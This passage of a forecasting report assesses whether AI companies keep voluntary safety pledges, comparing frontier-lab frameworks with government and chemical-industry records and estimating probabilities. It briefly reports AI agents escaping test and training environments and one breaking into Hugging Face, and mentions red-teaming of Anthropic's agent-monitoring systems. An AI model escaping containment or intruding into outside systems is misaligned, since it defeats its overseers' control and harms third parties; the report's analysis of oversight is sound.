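Companies have met the first part. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. It then released the model, as its policy allowed, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. No signatory appears to have announced meeting the second part. So, as far as outsiders can see, no company has yet kept or broken the promise.

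The company also decides whether the condition for halting has been met. It picks the tests, interprets the results and judges its own safeguards while it has a finished model it wants to sell. A company that wanted to avoid halting could conclude that its safeguards were just good enough, without openly breaking its promise.

The missing filters at Anthropic show another way the condition can go unnoticed. For 11 months, a safeguard the company relied on was not working in one part of its operations, and the people deciding whether the risk was acceptable presumably didn't know. The Seoul text describes a different situation, since Anthropic could have turned the filters on. But a promise to stop when safeguards fail can only work if someone finds out that they have failed.

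The wording of the commitments also gives companies room to avoid halting. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% for its commitment to halt, and most at 25% or less. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its highest threshold but doesn't mention withdrawing a model that is already in use. Meta promises to stop if it can't reduce the risk, but only when its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might no longer apply once a competitor's model could do the same. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable".

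METR's lists show that six companies promised in some form to halt both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's change of policy leaves five, and its reasons for the change would apply to them too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's IPO filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

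### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its own thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could increase models' capabilities faster than people can work out how to control them.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach the capability threshold under Anthropic's policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

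Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In a report published the day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. Zinner notes that the two are consistent, because the report's finding is about a single model and the decision is about where the company's research is heading.

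The change had been coming for some months, and METR thinks Anthropic was slow to acknowledge it. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

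METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. With a figure that close, the public statement was accurate but not very informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold would then be a tenth of a standard deviation away:

(2 − 1.97) ÷ 0.3 = 0.1

That corresponds to a 46% chance that the true figure was already above two. Anthropic believed the estimate was too high, which would lower the chance somewhat, but not as far as "not yet" implies.

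METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November at the latest. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

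Cotra was relying on a second METR report, from the deeper investigation mentioned earlier. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, as AP (2026) reported. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive information, and this reason has more to do with safety than most, but the public still can't check METR's conclusion.

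The threshold did not trigger a pause. In the two days after the announcement, Zinner found only that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" and planned further reports. Under its policy for this stage, Anthropic plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models are pursuing the right aims. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

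Anthropic deserves some credit for making the announcement, since it could have waited for firmer data. Its policy sensibly let it act on expectations, because evidence of faster progress is available only after the progress has happened. But the announcement first appeared in an amended version of the share-sale document, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares must by law tell investors about important risks, so the case is weaker evidence about voluntary openness than it first appears.

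Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February and announced that it had reached the threshold in November. We can't know whether the old policy would have forced a pause, because Anthropic might have had sufficient safeguards and had also redefined the threshold in the meantime. But a forecaster who asked in 2025 only whether Anthropic would obey its policy on reaching a threshold would have missed the likelier outcome, that the policy would change first.

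### Which promises are now law

Two laws have turned parts of the frameworks into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers. Its central requirement, as quoted by METR, is that they "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. One way to comply is to sign the EU's code of practice.

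| Seoul promise | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Required | Signatories must give one to the EU's AI Office |
| Set thresholds | Framework must describe how the company defines and assesses them | Signatories must define measurable levels of risk |
| Be open about implementation | Required for new models, with summaries of risk assessments | Mostly through reports to the AI Office |
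| Halt if risks are too high | Only if the company's own framework promises it | Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |

The EU code is stricter about thresholds than most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded. It requires a company to set at least one risk level higher than its model has reached so far, so that the company decides in advance what would worry it. The code is less helpful to outsiders, because a company can satisfy it with a document the public never sees in full.

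Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, whereas the Seoul text set no penalty. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a violation would be harder to prove if the framework is vague. The maximum fine is also tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, so the law's main effect may come from the embarrassment of a public case.

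A framework that a large developer publishes in 2026 is not good evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because California requires it. The 12 frameworks that companies had published by March 2025 are better evidence.

The laws could also discourage companies from promising much, since a regulator might now enforce any firm commitment in a framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. If regulators hold the company only to the compliance document, its more ambitious promises will stay voluntary.

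SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This turns the Seoul promise of transparency about revisions into a legal duty. The law still allows a company to remove a promise to halt, as long as the company publishes its reasons.

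## How far the government record carries over to AI companies

In a typical open government plan, the government completes about two-thirds of its pledges. The companies that signed the White House commitments passed a little over half of the tests that researchers set them, and 60% of the Seoul signatories have published a safety framework. These figures measure different things and would not be so close if the researchers had counted differently, so they are not evidence that governments and AI companies both keep roughly 60% of their voluntary promises.

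### Why the similar figures prove little

| | OGP plans | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | About 67% | 52–54% | 60% |
| What it measures | Average share of a plan's pledges that the government completed | Average share of 30 tests that a company passed | Share of 20 companies with a framework |
| Who judged | The IRM, from documents and interviews | Wang and colleagues, from company documents | METR, from company documents |
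| Deadline | End of the plan | None | February 2025 |
| Another reasonable figure | 57% of all pledges | 41% of commitments kept | 30% with conditions for halting both development and deployment |

The Seoul figure seems to be up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies on evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework. The index doesn't cover the other six signatories without one. Of those six, IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Counting these two partial cases would raise the rate to 70%.

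The other two figures change just as easily with the method of calculation. The White House average gives every test the same weight, so public reporting, with seven tests, counts for more than twice as much as the security of model weights, with three. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall from 53% to 48%. The OGP rate falls to about one in three if only fully completed pledges count. Someone could therefore choose methods that make the three figures nearly match or differ widely.

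The Seoul figure also comes from only 20 signatory companies. Even if they were a random sample, 12 successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 39% to 78%, a range that includes almost any figure the OGP might have reported.

### Whether AI pledges show the same patterns

Comparing the two records in detail is a better test. Four patterns in the open government record are clear enough to look for among AI companies.

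Governments often completed pledges without changing much, and only one in five pledges brought strong early results. Many AI companies' safety frameworks also seem to have changed little. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. But nobody has counted how many frameworks have changed a company's decisions, so the one-in-five figure has no AI equivalent.

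At least one framework seems to have changed a company's behavior. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the top level of cyberattack ability in its framework. A model at that level could, for instance, break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, as its framework required, and halted any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. This is probably the closest a company has come to carrying out a promise to halt, although OpenAI stopped only part of the work.

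OpenAI had other reasons to act. In the previous three weeks, its AI agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times and had once broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra results as signs of growing risk in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. So it might have tightened its controls even without a framework.

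The second pattern is that open government pledges became easier to check without becoming more ambitious. AI companies' pledges have not clearly become easier to check. Their thresholds are still rarely numerical, as the Future of Life Institute also found in earlier editions of its index. Joint pledges have not steadily improved either. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a deadline, but the Paris Call of 2026 has none. The IRM probably helped governments improve by telling them which pledges were too vague. AI companies get similar criticism from researchers, but no one is responsible for giving it before they sign.

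Capacity matters for companies too, but it seems to work differently. The Open Government Partnership found that richer members completed more of their pledges. Among AI companies, members of the Frontier Model Forum did much better than the others on both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Yet Magic, a start-up, published a safety framework, while IBM and Samsung, which are far richer, did not. xAI could presumably afford safety staff, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A poor government may lack the money or skill to keep a pledge, but a large AI company that fails to write a document more likely had other priorities.

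The last pattern, reversal, is at least as strong among companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks included conditions for halting both development and deployment, by METR's count in December 2025. By comparison, the second Trump administration clearly reversed 19% of the pledges completed under the last US plan. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because weakening a pledge is less than reversing it. The finding on Google DeepMind is also debatable. One reviewer thought the company had effectively voided its earlier promise to pause, but METR still found conditions for halting in its framework.

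Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also dropped earlier bans on military uses of their AI, again removing a limit that was working against their interests.

The causes of reversal differ, however. In the United States, a new president undid a predecessor's work. The four AI companies loosened their promises under the same chief executives who had made them. Forecasters also get much less warning of a competitor's next model than of an election, which is scheduled years ahead.

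### What should raise or lower a forecast for a company

Commercial rivalry should lower the forecast most for promises that would slow a company down. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of them made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

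Stopping is expensive for a company even when no rival is close behind, because it has already paid for the staff and computers and earns nothing from a model it can't sell. Few open government pledges are as expensive to keep.

Rivalry and cost don't make a pause impossible, though. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow down, and warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls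 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it had also delayed training.

This counts against Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, that the company would not slow down on its own. But the pause is not a kept pledge, because nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training. The company chose when to pause and can resume when it wants. The episode suggests that the forecast probability of a costly halt should be low but not close to zero, and that a company can do more than its written policy commits it to, as well as less.

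Wealth and technical skill should make a leading developer more likely to keep a promise to do a specific task that it can finish by itself. They don't help much when the promise depends on rivals or governments, or on research that nobody has done yet.

Customers and investors can push companies to keep their promises or to break them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That makes companies more likely to keep visible promises. They are more likely to break promises that cost them sales, but they sometimes keep those too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a Pentagon contract.

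Secrecy has less effect on whether a company keeps a promise than on whether anyone can tell. The institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, and it had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Sometimes the company itself lacks the information. Asked about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits, because a human made the final decision. A forecaster should therefore specify whether the question is about a company keeping a promise or about outsiders being able to confirm that it did, which is less likely.

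Fast-changing technology makes long-term promises less reliable. Building a register of company owners is much the same task five years after a government promises it. But OpenAI first wrote its framework in 2023, and less than three years later it had a model that might have reached the top level for cyberattacks. Companies have good reasons to revise their policies as the technology changes, but each revision is also a chance to remove a promise. The predicted chance that a promise is kept should therefore fall faster over time for an AI company than for a government.

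The lack of an agreed assessor should lower it further. METR, an outside reviewer, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities that public documents could not have revealed. But METR works with companies that invite it in, and the companies have not agreed on one body to check them all.

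A newer White House agreement may help a little. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, which President Trump published. The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But a moral obligation to hire an auditor is still weaker than the OGP's arrangement, in which governments don't choose their assessors.

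### What happened when chemical companies made a similar promise

Research on other industries gives some idea of how much an assessor matters. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a programme that the main US trade association for chemical manufacturers created in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. This origin was typical. Nash found that trade associations adopted environmental codes in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

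Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. Its codes specified the kinds of work a company should do but not the results it should achieve. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. It assessed its own progress once a year. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

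*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used reports that US factories had to file with the government on their toxic chemical releases between 1987 and 1996. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

A simple total of emissions would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then compared each facility with what they would expect from others of its size in the same line of business:

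relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

The study found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In its simpler models, members improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

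The chemical industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Someone looking only at members of Responsible Care would have seen large reductions and might have credited the program. The studies of AI companies have no comparison group of non-members.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave these companies some protection from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this adverse selection. It is one of three standard problems with such schemes, along with moral hazard, in which members sign up but don't do the work, and free riding, in which firms enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

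The study is limited to one programme in one country, and its models explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. Responsible Care also covered matters that King and Lenox did not measure, such as worker safety and emergency preparation.

Even so, it resembles the safety frameworks more closely than most OGP pledges do. Companies facing public distrust agreed to adopt a management system, and they set their own targets and reported on themselves. Counting the members that had adopted the codes might have produced a very high completion rate without measuring pollution at all.

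By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the wider programme. King also says that successful schemes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules.

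The American nuclear industry had most of these. The plants' operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a voluntary body. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. There were few operators, and regulation limited competition between them. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also in the background, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

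Like the nuclear industry, AI has few leading companies, but unlike nuclear companies, they compete intensely. It is less clear whether AI has a regulator in the background. California can now fine large developers that break their own frameworks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. So the American government can stop a model, but it has not yet shown that it would stop one because a company broke a safety promise.

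### When to use the open government record

The best argument for using the OGP record is that it is large and a single body scored it, mostly before people were thinking about AI, so a forecaster can't adjust it to suit a favourite company. Someone who knew the record well in 2024 could also have predicted that many companies would publish a framework, that some frameworks would make little difference, and that promises without legal backing would be easy to undo.

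The most important AI promise could require a company to give up a large part of its income, at a moment it cannot predict, while its rivals carry on. The OGP record contains almost nothing like that, which is the best argument for discarding the record. On that view, an average from thousands of government pledges about budgets and registers only makes a guess look precise. Responsible Care is a closer comparison, and AI companies now have a record of their own.

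The argument for discarding the record is stronger for any promise that would cost a company much time or many sales. For cheaper promises, the choice matters less than it seems. One way to combine the two records is to treat the OGP rate as if it came from *w* earlier AI cases:

estimate = (0.57 × *w* + number kept) ÷ (*w* + number of AI cases)

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published a framework. The estimated chance that a company keeps this kind of promise is 59% if the OGP record counts as much as ten AI cases, and 58% if it counts as much as 100. Only six of the 20 published conditions for halting both development and deployment. The estimate for that kind of promise is 39% with a weight of ten and 53% with a weight of 100. The OGP record should get less weight when a promise would cost the company more.

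| Kind of AI pledge | How informative the OGP record is | Main adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A government promises a specific task | Very | Small |
| A company promises a document or tool by a set date | Fairly | Up for leading developers, down for others |
| A company promises to keep testing, reporting or sharing information | Somewhat | Down, and further for longer periods |
| A company promises security measures that outsiders can't see | Slightly | Down if the forecast requires public proof |
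| A company promises to halt or delay a model | Hardly at all | Far down |

The one-in-five rate of strong early results and the Responsible Care study are better guides than any completion rate to whether a pledge will make AI safer.

Many commitments, including the Paris Call, contain several of these kinds of promise. A forecaster should separate the promises before choosing a starting rate, because a single probability for the whole document would be too low for some promises and too high for others.

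## Forecasting current AI pledges

The Paris Call contains about ten separate promises and no dates, so a single probability that its signatories will keep it would mean very little. It is better to pick one promise and forecast it in four steps.

1. Rewrite the promise so that a stranger could check it. The new version says who must act, what they must do, by when, and what evidence would settle the matter.
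2. Choose a starting rate from the most similar group of past pledges that has enough cases to trust.
3. Turn the rate into odds and adjust them for cost, the signatory's capacity, outside monitoring and legal backing.
4. Estimate separately the chances that the signatory will do what it promised, that this will change its conduct, and that the result will last.

The first step often takes the most work, and even the original text of a pledge can vary between publishers. The version of the Paris Call that the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for immediate results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published the same day, adds "verification".

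Rewriting a promise so that anyone can check it tends to make it stricter, so it helps to forecast the original wording too. A company might have a 97% chance of keeping the vague original and a 40% chance of keeping the checkable version. The 57-point gap would come from the vague wording.

In the third step, a helpful factor might multiply the odds by 1.5 and a serious obstacle might halve them. Nobody has measured these multipliers for AI companies, so they are guesses, but writing them down lets others dispute each one. The factors also overlap. A rich company tends to have both capable staff and outside reviewers, so a forecaster who counts each in full may be counting its wealth twice.

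The Open Government Partnership's regressions offer actual numbers, but they compare whole plans, so a forecaster can't simply add them to the odds of one pledge. Adding the 0.10 coefficient for a regular forum to odds of 1.33 to 1 would raise a forecast from 57% to 59%. Adding ten points to the probability would raise it to 67%. Neither is right. If half of all plans had a forum, those plans would have a completion rate of about 62%, so a forum would multiply the average odds by:

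(0.62 ÷ 0.38) ÷ (0.57 ÷ 0.43) ≈ 1.23

Even this assumes that the gap between plans applies to every pledge in them, but a forum might help only with the easy ones. Adding several coefficients can also push a forecast above 100%. A pledge that starts at 80% would reach 105% after adding 10 points for a forum and 15 for a rich country.

### Four forecasts

The probabilities in the table are judgements made for this report. The low and high figures come from pessimistic and optimistic readings of the same evidence. The last two columns give a central estimate and a range, and both include the chance that the signatory doesn't keep the promise at all.

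| Promise, as rewritten | Done by end of 2027: low | Central | High | Done, and changes conduct | Done, and lasts through 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI lets outsiders test its top model | 65% | 80% | 90% | 25% (10–40%) | 70% (50–85%) |
| Paris Call governments run a channel for incident alerts | 15% | 35% | 55% | 10% (5–25%) | 30% (10–50%) |
| Anthropic keeps publishing risk reports | 80% | 90% | 95% | 40% (20–60%) | 75% (60–90%) |
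| A developer halts, if its safeguards fall short | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% (10–60%) | 15% (5–35%) |

The figures in the last row, unlike the others, apply only if safeguards fall short. "Lasts" means the halt continues until the safeguards are good enough, even if that takes more than three months.

### Outside testing by companies

The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate", and the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs further qualifies this with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changes nothing could fairly claim to comply, so the chance that a signatory clearly breaks this promise as written is only a few per cent.

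In a checkable version, before the company releases its most capable model of 2027, it provides enough access for evaluators it does not own to test the model for severe risks. The company or the evaluators publish what they tested and found by 31 December 2027.

The OGP base rate gives a starting rate of 57%, and so does the share of red-teaming tests passed by the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. The match is partly luck, because only some of those tests were about outsiders.

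For Anthropic and OpenAI, the odds should go up. Both had agreed by the end of 2024 to let the US government's institute test their models, and both signed the White House agreement of September 2026, which focuses on independent audits. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who get roughly the access of an employee. Testing costs time and may turn up something embarrassing, but it doesn't by itself stop a release. Tripling the odds for all this gives 80%:

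1.33 × 3 ≈ 4, or 4 to 1

Reputation may help too. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals who lost those recruits then became more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it suggests why a company might keep up a visible practice that no law requires.

The low estimate of 65% allows for a rushed release or test results that stay private. OpenAI has released one model without a safety report, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model, and it could use the same argument again.

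A central estimate of about 35% seems more reasonable for Cohere or Mistral AI. Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum did much worse on their White House commitments, and Mistral AI has yet to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The question may never arise for Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other developers' models.

Outside testing changes conduct if the evaluators' findings lead the company to delay or restrict a model or add a safeguard. At most about 30% of completed open government pledges had brought a major change by the end of the plan, and 30% of 80% is 24%. A company that lets outsiders test its model in 2027 will probably do so again in 2028, since none of the three largest developers has stopped outside testing.

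If a company releases a flagship model without naming an outside tester, the central estimate should fall below 50%. A law requiring testing and auditing, such as the one Amodei has proposed, could raise it above 95%, but the forecast would then no longer be about a voluntary promise.

### Incident alerts between governments

The Paris Call says that policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details that follow are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a few governments could do by holding a meeting.

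A forecaster could test the stronger reading by asking whether, by the end of 2027, at least five of the nine governments on the Dutch list will have a working channel for alerting one another to serious AI incidents. Each of the five would need a named office in charge, and at least one would need to confirm publicly that the channel was running.

The 57% rate for government pledges is a sensible start, but three adjustments are needed:

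- In Vossler and Foti's study, governments had completed 45% of their pledges after one year and 63% after two. A deadline about a year away therefore roughly halves the odds.
- The text names no lead institution, which is also how the Seoul promise on risk thresholds lapsed. That multiplies the odds by perhaps 0.6.
- Governments can build on their existing arrangements for cyber incidents, and a year of attacks by AI agents has given them a reason to. That multiplies the odds by perhaps 1.4.

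1.33 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.4 ≈ 0.56

Those odds give a probability of about 35%. The high estimate is 55% because governments can agree on a channel quickly when they want one. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and those two governments trust each other less than most of the Paris signatories do.

Outside monitoring is weak. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, four civil society groups signed the declaration, including SaferAI, whose staff have graded companies' safety frameworks. These groups could check on progress, but the declaration doesn't give them that job. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

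Even a working channel might change little. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States did not sign, so the governments on the channel may not be the first to hear of an incident. Some alerts would also stay secret. The 10% estimate assumes that if the channel exists, there is about a 30% chance that an alert visibly leads another government to act.

The next useful evidence may come from the G20. The UK wants to take international AI standards to the group's 2027 meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). If the plans for that meeting put one country in charge of incident reporting, the central estimate should rise to about 60%. If nobody is in charge of it by mid-2027, the estimate should fall to about 20%.

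### Continued risk reports

Anthropic's current safety policy requires it to publish reports on the risks of its models as a whole. It published one in February 2026 and another in August. To count as keeping the promise in 2027, it would have to publish at least two more, each giving and explaining a conclusion on every main danger.

The best starting rate for this forecast is 76%, the share of public reporting tests passed by the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments. Anthropic passed all of them. The reports cost little for a company of its size, and its own staff can write them. METR has reviewed parts of both reports, so people would notice if they stopped. In a September essay, Amodei listed the August report among the ways Anthropic informs the public about AI's risks, which would make dropping the reports awkward. Tripling the odds to account for these factors raises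 the estimate from 76% to about 90%.

Legal backing adds little to that number, because Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance and its wider risk reports may still be voluntary. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a stronger duty, which would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents.

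Anthropic is more likely to cut detail from its reports than to stop publishing them. It has already redacted important evidence about the pace of its research, and a company that sells shares has more reason to be careful about what it admits. If the question also required an outside reviewer to see a full, unredacted report, the central estimate should be nearer 70%.

Turning on the bioweapon filters would change how Anthropic protects its models, but disclosing in the August report that they were missing did not. The 40% estimate is the chance that at least one report in 2027 describes such a change that the company made because of its own assessment. The estimate is higher than the equivalent one for outside testing partly because Anthropic writes the reports and can choose its examples, which is also a reason to trust the examples less.

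The 75% estimate that Anthropic's duty to publish risk reports will last through 2028 allows for the possibility that the company will rewrite its policy again. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training less than two and a half years after making it, and the reporting duty is less than a year old. A gap of more than eight months between reports would be an early warning that the duty might not last.

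For a developer that has published only model cards, it would be better to start the forecast at 76% and not adjust it. Google and xAI have both published model cards late.

### A promise to halt

A company that promises to halt if its safeguards fall short can find no shortfall, find one and halt, or find one and carry on.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that a company acknowledges a shortfall by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance that it then halts. The outcomes are:

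- no test of the promise: 85%
- a shortfall and a halt: 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%
- a shortfall and no halt: 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%

Counting every unbroken promise as kept gives a forecast of about 90%. But a company that was certain to ignore its promise would still score 85%, because this kind of promise usually doesn't require it to do anything. The 57% base rate is a poor guide here because it measures how often governments acted on pledges that required them to act whatever happened.

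A record of actual halts would be misleading too, because companies judge their own safeguards. Those most willing to halt are probably also the most willing to admit a shortfall, so the companies that would have carried on might never appear in the record.

The forecast therefore has to be conditional on safeguards falling short. If the company's staff, or an outside evaluator with access, conclude in 2027 that its safeguards don't keep a model's risks below the company's own threshold, will the company stop developing and deploying that model within two weeks?

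Six companies had promised in their frameworks to halt both development and deployment, and the Future of Life Institute found that four of them had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Suppose that a company whose promise is intact has a 50% chance of obeying it, and that a company with a weakened promise has a 20% chance of stopping anyway:

(2 ÷ 6) × 0.50 + (4 ÷ 6) × 0.20 = 0.30

The 50% and the 20% are guesses, so the range in the table is wide. A forecaster assessing a particular company should read its current framework and use whichever figure fits.

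Recent events are the reason this forecast is not lower. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has moved the start of a training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. No particular security incident prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

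But these pauses were short, the companies chose their length, and neither company is known to have withdrawn a model that was already earning money. The estimate for a halt that lasts as long as the problem does is therefore lower, at 15%.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Nobody outside the company could tell when that had happened, so this apparent promise to halt would be hard to check. The Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms is easier to check, and covers models in training and internal use. It would ensure that a company can halt, but not that it will choose to.

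A company can also pause part of its research without reducing the danger much. A model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland, who works at the project, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and the group itself wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Still, a forecaster should ask whether a promised halt covers one training run or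 all the research the model could speed up.

One public case of a company finding a shortfall would be more informative than the whole OGP record. An agreement among rivals to stop together should raise the estimate considerably, because it would remove the main disadvantage of stopping alone. A law that let a government block a model should also raise it considerably.

### The limits proposed by Altman and Brockman

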